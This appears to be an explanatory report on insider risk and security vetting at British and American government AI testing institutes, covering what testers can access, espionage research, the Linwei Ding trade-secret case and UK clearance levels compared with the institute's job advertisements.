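# Insider risk and personnel vetting at government AI testing institutes

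## What do government AI testing institutes do, and what do their staff see?

A government AI testing institute is a public body that measures what advanced AI models can do and how well their protections work, often before the public can use them. The models' developers, of which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known, give the institutes access by agreement. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023. The European Union, Japan and several other governments followed.

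Staff give a model tasks with a measurable goal, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. They also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. They report the results to the government and to the developer, which can then fix the weak points.

This work gives a small group early access to powerful models and early knowledge of their dangers. Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation or its partners, either deliberately, such as by selling a jailbreak, or carelessly, such as by leaving a laptop on a train.

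### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it the jobs of evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. The department said the institute would not be a regulator.

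Peter Kyle, then science secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that a minister told Parliament the institute would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, the institute's website still placed it in the old department.

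The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations teams. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, but does not give the number of years this covers.

Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped set up the AI Security Institute, became its director in August 2026, and the civil servant Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade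 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The US centre

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to Goldman's 2026 Fortune article, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

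The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The comparison may slightly understate the centre's resources. Congress also approved $55 million in January 2026 for NIST's wider work on AI research and measurement, and the centre can presumably draw on some of the staff this money pays for. Still, Goldman cites an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, which found the centre underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts.

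It has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, after days in the job. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

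Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry about the centre's independence. New reporting lines also matter for insider risk, because each one can add people who learn what the testers found.

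### Access by agreement

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the junior minister Narayan told Parliament that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". It had tested more than 30 since November 2023. Some of these relationships now go beyond testing. The institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

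In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Those agreements cover evaluation before release as well as later assessment and research. Goldman reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

Developers can withhold access to their models as well as grant it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this had not happened before with an Anthropic model. The reason became clearer two weeks later, when Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models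 from the British testers until the US government had examined them. A senior official described this as standing policy for every new frontier model.

That dispute shows how easily access can stop, although it was about national priority and nobody accused British staff of leaking. A leak by a member of staff would give a developer a much better reason to stop sharing, and the institute would have no power to make it resume.

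### What staff can hold, from least to most sensitive

The least sensitive models that institutes test are those anyone can use. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour.) Both performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The US centre published its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro in May 2026, which Republican senator Ted Budd cites in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). Nobody needs an insider to get these models, but the tests themselves are sensitive because a developer who saw the questions in advance could train a model to score well on them or to look harmless.

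Testers also work with unreleased models. They typically send prompts through an interface to a model running on the developer's computers and get its answers back. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the House of Lords heard in June 2026 that the UK institute was among a handful of bodies with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Mythos can find and exploit flaws in software, so criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to use it before defenders had prepared. A rival developer would want access to learn how far behind it was, or to collect answers and train its own model on them.

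Versions with reduced safeguards are more dangerous because they could help someone planning an attack whose requests the public version would refuse. Testers need them because they can't tell how much information a model could provide about a pathogen if it refuses every question on the subject. Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that it had given the British and American testers access to several configurations of its models, ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards.

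Details of a developer's safeguards could let that person get past the public version too. In the same account, Anthropic said it had shared the design of its safeguards, weaknesses it already knew of and fine-grained content rules. The AI Security Institute likewise advertises "privileged access" to developers' approaches. The institute's own results give a rough idea of how valuable such knowledge is. Computer Weekly reported that the institute found a way around the protections of every system it tested, but that the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Anyone with the testers' notes could skip those hours of work, which are part of the protection. A competitor with weaker safeguards might also want the design in order to copy it.

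Unpublished findings about biological, chemical or cyber capability can be more useful than access to the model. An attacker who learns that a model gives real help with one difficult step in making a weapon knows which model to use and for what. A foreign government learns what its adversary's companies can do. Much of this is eventually published, though the delay can be long. The AI Security Institute has reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. But the institute did not publish its first analysis of trends across models until December 2025, after two years of testing, although it had published some evaluations of single models during that time (AI Security Institute, 2025). American staff now hold more unpublished material than before, because the US centre stopped publishing its findings in 2026.

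An undisclosed vulnerability is a flaw that a product's maker has not yet repaired or does not yet know about. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Criminals and intelligence services would pay for such a flaw while it remained unrepaired, because they could use it without further research. A tester working with a model as good at finding flaws as Mythos could also learn of flaws in other companies' software, which may take far longer than a day to repair.

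Release plans don't fit this ranking well, because they have more potential buyers than anything else a tester knows, yet disclosing them would seldom endanger anyone. Under the White House request of September 2026, for example, officials would examine every new model from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British do, so they would have to know that each model was coming. Rival developers and investors would also like to know. Google and Microsoft are listed companies, and early word of a strong or failed model could move their share prices, so the risk resembles insider dealing more than espionage.

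Staff may also learn how developers work internally. At the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the government about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They judged that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some of the evidence for such a judgement is public, but any non-public evidence would interest competitors of the company it came from.

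There is no public evidence that developers give either institute the weights of their closed models, their training data or their training code. The weights are the most important of these, because a thief who stole them could run the model indefinitely on other computers and train the safeguards out of it, whereas a stolen tester's login works only until the developer cancels the account. Much of what developers share with testers is private, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that they withhold these things, but testers can do most of the work described above without them.

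### Company secrets and state secrets

The items on this list are either trade secrets or state security information. A trade secret, such as the design of a safeguard or the date of a release, is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. State security information is material whose disclosure could damage a country's defence, intelligence work or public safety, such as a finding that a model can help to build a weapon. Companies protect their secrets mainly through confidentiality agreements and lawsuits. Governments classify theirs, restrict access to authorised people, and prosecute those who disclose them.

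A score for a new model's hacking ability is both commercially valuable to its developer and of military interest to a state. Until 2026 the US centre could publish such scores. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed that June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the same kind of ability. A score that officials get through that process may be a state secret, even if the developer already has an almost identical one.

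Vetting means looking into a person's background, finances, loyalties and conduct, both before they start and while they work. It may lead to a security clearance, which is a formal decision that the person may see classified material up to a stated level. An unreleased model is not classified merely because it is valuable or dangerous, so a person may be able to work on one without a clearance.

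Secondments, in which someone works temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another, make the trade-secret problem worse. The UK institute's careers page mentions secondments and consulting contracts. An engineer seconded from one developer might have a clean record and no sympathy for any foreign power, and still be the wrong person to read a rival's safeguard designs.

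## Who misuses inside access, and how much of it can vetting catch?

A secondee who reads a rival's safeguard designs may do harm without planning to. Other insiders steal on purpose, and some disclose secrets because they think the public should know them. Vetting catches only some of these people because it mainly covers past conduct, and many insiders had done nothing wrong when they joined.

### Routes from access to harm

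Of the ways insiders misuse access, spying for a foreign state has the longest record. Much of the evidence comes from PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after the arrest of a spy ring in the Navy. Herbig (2017) used its database for *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study of 209 Americans who spied or committed related offences. The 67 who began in 1990 or later most resemble AI testers, because three-quarters were civilians and they were better educated than earlier spies.

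Of the 66 whose start is known, 39 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives drew in the other 11.

An approach from a foreign contact can look like a normal professional exchange. In 2011 Benjamin Bishop, a cyber defence specialist working as a contractor for the US Pacific Command, met a Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in Hawaii and began an affair with her. She asked for help with her research, and he took classified documents home to prepare his answers. A court sentenced him in 2014 to just over seven years in prison. The authorities never charged the student, so it remains unclear whether she was working for anyone. AI testers also go to conferences and answer researchers' questions, and much of what they know would sound like ordinary talk about work.

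Theft for a competitor is harder to count. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) draws its statistics mainly from federal criminal courts and excludes cases settled out of court. Companies have good reasons to settle trade-secret disputes quietly, so such a collection probably misses many of these thefts. An insider may also take secrets unprompted, to start a company or to impress a future employer.

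A tester could also trade on early knowledge of a listed company's model without passing a secret to anyone. Vetting at hiring can't detect a trade the person hasn't yet thought of. Financial regulators have long dealt with this problem, but AI testing institutes have very little experience with it.

People who leak out of conviction usually want an audience. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in a CIA journal, Wilder (2017) explains that a 2003 article on the psychology of espionage left out leaking because it was not a leading threat then, but that it has since become one. Herbig's figures are consistent with this. The database records no cases of secrets going directly to the public among Americans who began before 1990, compared with seven among those who began later.

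Testing institutes may be prone to such leaks. Many of their staff presumably took the job because they worry about AI, and the US centre no longer publishes its findings. A tester who believed that a model on sale was dangerous and that the government was keeping quiet about it might feel obliged to speak out. Whether the leak served the public would depend largely on what was leaked, since a test score helps people understand the risk while a working jailbreak mostly helps attackers.

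Insiders can cause harm through carelessness, without any motive. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on security, warns in *Personnel Security* about colleagues sharing passwords and leaving computers unlocked. PERSEREC's and Carnegie Mellon's collections cover deliberate acts, so they can't show whether carelessness does more damage than malice. Vetting does little to prevent carelessness, since a person with a spotless record may still leave a computer unlocked.

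Of the 62 offenders Herbig lists who held no security clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of classified information. One of the ten, Ronald Pelton, formerly of the National Security Agency, received a life sentence.

For an AI tester, the usual version of this is much less dramatic and may be legal. The tester takes a job with a developer, already knowing which attacks worked against a rival's safeguards and which wasted time. The new employer benefits even if the tester never mentions the old job, because the tester will know which attacks to try first. Testers can promise not to disclose this knowledge, but they can't return it when they leave, as they would equipment.

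### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an employee of an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer and Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he began stealing three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took chip designs and other information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

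China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts the events as the jury heard them. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company and ran it as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He resigned around the end of 2023 and was arrested in March 2024.

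A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. The espionage law requires proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that.

Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. Ding got 12 months in total, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

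The split verdict shows that the labels "foreign state" and "competitor" fit some cases poorly. Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power. Yet his company's seed money came from MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that took a stake in return. In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. A vetting officer who looked only for contact with a foreign intelligence service could have missed the people with an interest in what Ding knew.

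Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the engineer's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet the theft went on for almost a year at one of the world's richest technology companies, and he was still working there eight months after it ended.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Ding meant to steal when Google hired him in 2019, so a background check then would probably have found little. By 2023, he had an undeclared second career and had moved confidential files to a private account. Google could have noticed either, but only by paying attention to an employee who had already passed the entry checks.

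Ding's case only partly applies to testing institutes, because he stole plans for the systems used to train models, which testers don't normally need. It also doesn't show how many other engineers do the same. But the timing matters for any employer whose staff become more valuable to outsiders as they learn.

### Why no institute has a known case

No one at a government AI testing institute is publicly known to have deliberately misused their access. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't support strong conclusions.

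The institutes are young. The British and American ones turned three in November 2026, and Ding had been at Google for three years before he stole anything. Their staffs are also small, so they could go years without a case by chance. If one tester in a thousand misused their access each year, a group of 300 would still have about a 40% chance of producing no case in three years.

Some cases take decades to become public, and others never do. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several US government agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study, notes that the government's classified records contain more spies than the public ones. Prosecutors sometimes drop a case to keep secrets out of open court.

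A testing institute would have a further reason to keep quiet about a leak, since it could lose its access to models if the news got out. The developer whose secret leaked might also prefer silence, especially if the secret was a weakness it had not yet fixed. An institute might therefore dismiss someone, or let them resign, without the public ever learning why.

### When insiders turn

Vetting at hiring works best against people who already mean harm. The PERSEREC studies suggest such people are rare. Herbig and Wiskoff examined 150 Americans who had spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2001, and concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to betray them. Most spies decide later, as their opportunities, needs and circumstances change.

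The British Insider Data Collection Study, which NPSA's predecessor published in 2013, also includes insider acts by employees who had no malicious intent when they joined and whose loyalties changed afterwards. NPSA cites these acts as a reason to treat personnel security as a continuing responsibility.

The exceptions have been serious. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an American academic, and told him to look for a job with access to classified information. He became an analyst at the State Department, where he obtained a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance. He and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years. The Cubans also recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Montes became the top analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years.

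Entry checks exist to stop these people, but the checks let them through. A patient foreign intelligence service can choose someone with a clean record, which is what vetting officers look for. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six spies who gained or kept a clearance while actively spying. They stress that clearance procedures were never designed to identify spies, which is the job of counterintelligence officers, who ask different questions.

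Vetting officers look for problems such as debts, heavy drinking, drug use, crime and lies on a form. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies showed at least one of the concerns listed in the official US guidelines for granting clearances. But the same problems are common enough among cleared staff, and spies are rare enough, that Herbig and Wiskoff say these factors cannot predict espionage by themselves.

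Personal crises raise the same difficulty. In the months before they tried to spy, 41 of the 150 had gone through an upheaval such as a divorce, a bereavement or a new love affair. The figure comes from press reports, which probably missed other such cases. But many people divorce every year, and almost none of them try to spy.

Both PERSEREC studies rely on public sources, so they describe only spies whom the authorities identified and were willing to name. People who hid their intentions well from the start may be missing, which would make infiltration look rarer than it is. The subjects also differ from AI testers. Nearly half of the people in the 2002 study had no education beyond high school, and about half served in the armed forces. The exact percentages may not carry over to a testing institute, but the finding that most insiders turn after joining probably does, since it rests on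 the ordinary fact that people's lives change.

### What a single check can achieve

Even a fairly good check gives limited protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute has 300 staff and one of them will eventually misuse their access. Its check catches half of all future offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

Five per cent of the 299 honest staff is about 15 people. The institute therefore ends up with 15 or 16 names, and it has an even chance that the offender is not among them. A person on the list has only about a 3% chance of being the offender:

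0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 14.95) ≈ 0.03

Passing the check also lowers the chance that a member of staff is the offender, but by less than most people would guess. The chance falls from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 570.

An institute that turned away everyone on the list would lose about 15 good people for a 50% chance of stopping one bad one. That might be justified for a post with access to nuclear weapons, but it is a serious loss for an employer that competes with AI companies for a small number of specialists. It is more sensible to treat the flag as a reason to look again, since most people with a debt or an odd gap in their employment history can explain it in an interview.

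A stricter check would catch more offenders but also flag more honest staff. Suppose the institute lowered its threshold so that the check caught 90% of offenders and flagged 20% of honest staff. It would then have about 60 innocent people to investigate, and investigators would have less time for each person.

The example also assumes a high rate of offending by the standards of espionage. About two Americans a year are publicly known to have begun spying in the 1990s, and some 2.1 million people held Defense Department clearances in 2000. That is roughly one new spy a year for every million cleared people. At that rate, an institute of 300 would average one new spy in more than 3,000 years. The comparison is crude, because some spies had no clearance and many may have escaped notice. Leaks and thefts of trade secrets are also likely to be more common than spying. Still, the rarer the offence,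 the more innocent people a check flags for each offender it catches. If there were one offender among 3,000 staff at ten institutes, the same check would flag about 150 innocent people and would still miss the offender half the time.

Entry checks are still useful. They can expose a false CV or an undisclosed conviction, and they may deter some people who have something to hide. Herbig and Wiskoff call initial vetting necessary, particularly for young military recruits with money troubles, but they argue that the American system put too much of its effort into it.

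### Checks after hiring

Repeating the check seems the obvious remedy. If each round were independent of the others, the figures from the example would change as follows.

| Number of checks | Chance of missing the offender every time | Honest staff flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 15 |
| 2 | 25% | about 29 |
| 3 | 12.5% | about 43 |

Real checks are not independent, because asking the same questions about the same past mostly produces the same answers. A second round therefore adds little unless something has changed. The best argument for repeating checks is that a great deal can change. Someone who first decides to misuse their access in their third year may have had nothing to discover in their first, and for that person the assumed 50% success rate at hiring is far too high. Later checks help when they bring in new facts, such as a sudden debt, unexplained wealth,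 or a job offer from a company whose models the person is testing.

Whether anyone sees those facts in time depends on when reviews happen. At the time of the 2002 study, Americans with high-level clearances had a full review every five years. If Google had used the same interval, Ding's first review would have been in May 2024, after he had stolen the files, resigned and been taken into custody. Herbig and Wiskoff noticed the same problem in government, where some staff left before their review was due. They favoured random reviews over predictable ones, and automatic checks of criminal, credit and travel records that could prompt a full review at any time.

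A predictable review may even do harm. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, had run up debts after his marriage failed. He feared that his approaching five-year review would cost him his clearance and his job, so he tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union to pay off the debts. The FBI caught him. If his employer had offered help with debts, and told him so before the review, he would have had a better way out.

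Reviews also fail when investigators don't follow up on visible warning signs. James Hall, an army warrant officer, passed two reviews while selling documents to the Soviet and East German intelligence services, despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories.

Financial checks are now less useful than Hall's and Cavanagh's cases suggest. Herbig found that 68% of the Americans who began spying since 1990 received no payment, and that money was a motive for only 28%, down from 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were the next most common motive, at 22%. Bank statements won't reveal someone who acts out of loyalty to another country, a leaker, or a tester who takes know-how to a better-paid job, because the higher salary is legal.

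Colleagues often see more than investigators do, but they don't always act on it. Co-workers of Michael Allen, a civilian clerk at a US naval base in the Philippines, noticed that he copied too many documents, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. They reported him, and he went to prison. Jeffrey Carney, an air force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors he no longer wanted access to secrets and asked them to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and left his access in place. He spied for East Germany for years, and colleagues twice walked in while he was photographing documents, apologised for disturbing him and left.

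The managers of an AI testing institute could easily repeat the supervisors' mistake. Someone who can find a universal jailbreak in a few hours is also hard to replace, and a manager who has to test a model before its release next week has a strong reason to put off an awkward conversation. Staff may also hesitate to report a friend's troubles if doing so could end the friend's career. Herbig and Wiskoff cite a poll in which Americans were evenly split between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and speaking to the colleague first.

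Even when someone notices troubling behaviour, they may not pass the information on. According to NPSA's advice on monitoring, the British study found organisations in which one department knew and never told the others. The delay gave some insiders the chance to act and let others continue. Some organisations also did not regularly use the auditing tools they had. NPSA recommends combining personnel, physical and electronic records under one accountable person.

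Piecing together warning signs is harder at a testing institute than in an ordinary office. A secondee's home employer may hold the personnel file, the institute sees how the person behaves at work, and the developer has the record of what they typed into its model. Each could have part of the evidence without knowing that the others have some too. The three could agree on who tells whom before the secondment starts, which would take little effort.

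Herbig and Wiskoff also want employers to assess the job as well as the person. They describe how the US Marine Corps stopped sending inexperienced guards to posts in the Eastern Bloc after one of its guards at the Moscow embassy gave information to the Soviets. An AI testing institute could similarly rank its posts by how much scrutiny they need. Someone who tests models that anyone can download needs much less scrutiny than a colleague who knows the unrepaired weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. The colleague's checks should become more frequent when that knowledge grows, whatever their first background check found.

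## What security checks do staff of the UK institute pass?

Everyone who works for the British government goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a set of pre-employment checks. Above that are three security clearances, the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV), which is the most thorough. The department responsible for a post decides which level it needs. The UK institute requires different levels for different jobs, and the level seems to depend more on contact with classified work than on how much a person learns about developers' models.

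### From BPSS to DV

The vetting levels broadly follow the government's three classes of information. Most government information is OFFICIAL, and disclosing it would do moderate damage at worst, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. Disclosing SECRET material could threaten someone's life or harm the country's security. Disclosing TOP SECRET material could lead to deaths or do exceptionally grave damage to the armed forces.

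The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check allows access to OFFICIAL material. The employer's human resources team usually runs it after a candidate accepts a provisional offer. The employer confirms the candidate's identity and right to work in the UK, verifies at least three years of employment or study, and looks for unspent convictions, which are those the candidate must still disclose by law. In the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group also tells employers to consider false claims on a CV, unexplained gaps and conflicts of interest from a second job. Someone with only BPSS may see SECRET material in exceptional cases, under supervision and with written permission.

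A CTC adds a security questionnaire and checks of the employer's records on the person, spent and unspent convictions, and the files of MI5, the domestic security service. There is usually no interview. According to *National security vetting*, the government's guide to the levels, CTC is for posts that bring people close to public figures at risk of attack, let them into vulnerable sites unescorted, or give them material of value to terrorists. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) describes CTC as "not designed to manage access to sensitive information". An engineer who planned to take safeguard designs to a rival company would probably not appear in MI5's files.

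SC is the most widely held clearance. It adds a credit reference check and allows regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET. Vetting officers interview the applicant only if a concern remains, and they may review the person's finances in full if the credit check raises questions they can't otherwise settle. A department can also require SC for people who never handle SECRET papers but could do as much damage as those who do.

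DV is for people who work with TOP SECRET material frequently and without supervision. A vetting officer reviews the applicant's income, debts and assets, including those shared with a partner, and questions referees. The officer also interviews the applicant, usually by video call and for about three hours, on subjects including family, drug taking, foreign travel, hobbies and general political views, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the vetting service's guide for applicants.

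That service, UK Security Vetting, is part of the Cabinet Office and carries out the checks for all three clearances. The final decision may rest with the service, the department that needs the clearance, or a security unit shared by several departments. There is no pass mark, and the assessor weighs good and bad information together, giving some credit for openness. According to *SC*, its guidance pack for SC applicants, the service can also attach restrictions to a clearance or schedule an interim review of a particular risk, usually after 18 months to two years. A candidate with a worrying debt might therefore get the job and have the debt reviewed later.

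Officers search mostly British records, so they want applicants to have lived in the country for some time. The Home Office's *Security Checks* gives the usual periods as three years for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) measured the service against targets of 25 days for CTC and SC and 95 days for DV. The service aims to complete 85% of cases in that time.

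| Level | Material it normally opens | Usual UK residence | Time to complete | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | OFFICIAL | No fixed period, but extra evidence if abroad for six of the last 36 months | Weeks or less | None listed |
| CTC | OFFICIAL, plus people, sites and material at risk from terrorists | 3 years | Target of 25 days | Within 10 years |
| SC | SECRET | 5 years | Target of 25 days | Within 10 years |
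| DV | TOP SECRET | 10 years | Target of 95 days, sometimes over six months | Within 7 years |

An SC needs a formal review only after ten years, though some contractors have earlier reviews. Ten years is a long time in such a young field. For most holders, an SC granted when the UK institute opened in November 2023 needs no formal review until November 2033. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, joined the company, stole the files and left in less than five years.

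Managers can order a review sooner. Between reviews, clearance holders must report a new partner, a divorce, a change of nationality or trouble with the police, according to the version of *United Kingdom Security Vetting* for existing holders. DV holders must also complete a security appraisal form every year, according to *Aftercare and existing clearances*. Since most known insiders became a threat after they were hired, this form may be as useful as the long interview at the start, although it depends on people reporting their own troubles.

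### What the institute asks for

The AI Security Institute tells applicants on its careers page that vetting requirements vary by role and that some roles need none. That must mean none beyond BPSS, which covers every civil servant. The institute asks for BPSS in the standard text of its job advertisements and expresses a "strong preference" for people eligible for CTC. It says it will state any higher requirement in the advertisement.

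Several of the AI Security Institute's job advertisements from 2026 include a clearance requirement. *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, for a post building the protections around the institute's research systems, makes appointment conditional on Security Check (SC) clearance. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* sets the same condition for a post in the team that tests models' hacking ability before release. *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* requires SC clearance and possibly Developed Vetting (DV) too.

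The strictest and oldest requirement is in the AI Security Institute's advert for a chemical and biological *Research Scientist* post, which was online in October 2025. The institute wanted only people who held Developed Vetting (DV) or could obtain it.

Yet the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which was open to applicants until the end of September 2026, asked for no more than BPSS, with the usual preference for CTC. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) The same wording was online that summer in two of the institute's general invitations to researchers, an *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling future AI agents and another for the cyber and autonomy team.

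The access in the table below is an inference from the duties in each advertisement.

| Role | Date | Likely access | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, chemical and biological | Online October 2025 | Developers' assessments of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | DV, held or obtainable |
| Security engineer | Closed 19 July 2026 | Systems that protect models and test data | SC |
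| Programme manager, chemical and biological | Closed 19 July 2026 | Test plans and results, some classified work | SC, possibly DV |
| Expression of interest, cyber and autonomy | Online 30 July 2026 | Depends on the eventual post | BPSS, CTC preferred |
| Expression of interest, agent controls | Online 9 August 2026 | Depends on the eventual post | BPSS, CTC preferred |
| Programme manager, cyber and autonomy | Closed 30 August 2026 | Plans and results of tests before release | SC |
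| Misuse red team researcher or engineer | Closed 30 September 2026 | Findings about developers' safeguards | BPSS, CTC preferred |

The listed requirements do not get steadily stricter over time. The lightest has one of the latest deadlines, and the strictest is from the year before. The two expressions of interest are weak evidence either way, because the institute could set a higher level once it had a particular job to fill.

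Even the red team advertisement may understate the checks that recruits go through. The standard text is plainly old, since it contains the initials of DLUHC, a housing ministry that the government renamed in 2024. The institute may also vet some recruits later, because a department can start vetting whenever someone's duties change.

If the advertisements reflect practice, contact with classified work most likely explains the differences. The chemical and biological programme manager deals with the Ministry of Defence and its laboratory, and arranges access to classified computers. The equivalent manager on the cyber team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. A red team researcher mostly handles developers' information, which can be dangerous without being classified. The managers who coordinate the testing may therefore be vetted more closely than the researchers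 who find jailbreaks.

The rules don't require this. Information that let a stranger get a model's help with a weapon could plausibly threaten lives, which is part of the test for SECRET. It would certainly be of value to terrorists, which is a listed ground for CTC. So the institute could make CTC, and probably SC, compulsory for work on safeguards without a change in government policy.

There are fair reasons against stricter vetting. Few people can do this work, and some of the best live abroad. The developers' own engineers also know the safeguards, generally without government clearance. But a government tester may learn about the safeguards of several companies rather than just one, so a single leak from the institute could do more harm.

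### Two years of residence or five?

The institute gives applicants two different UK residence requirements for SC. Its careers page lists the usual requirement as at least two years of recent UK residence for CTC and SC, and at least ten for DV. The three 2026 advertisements that require SC all give five years.

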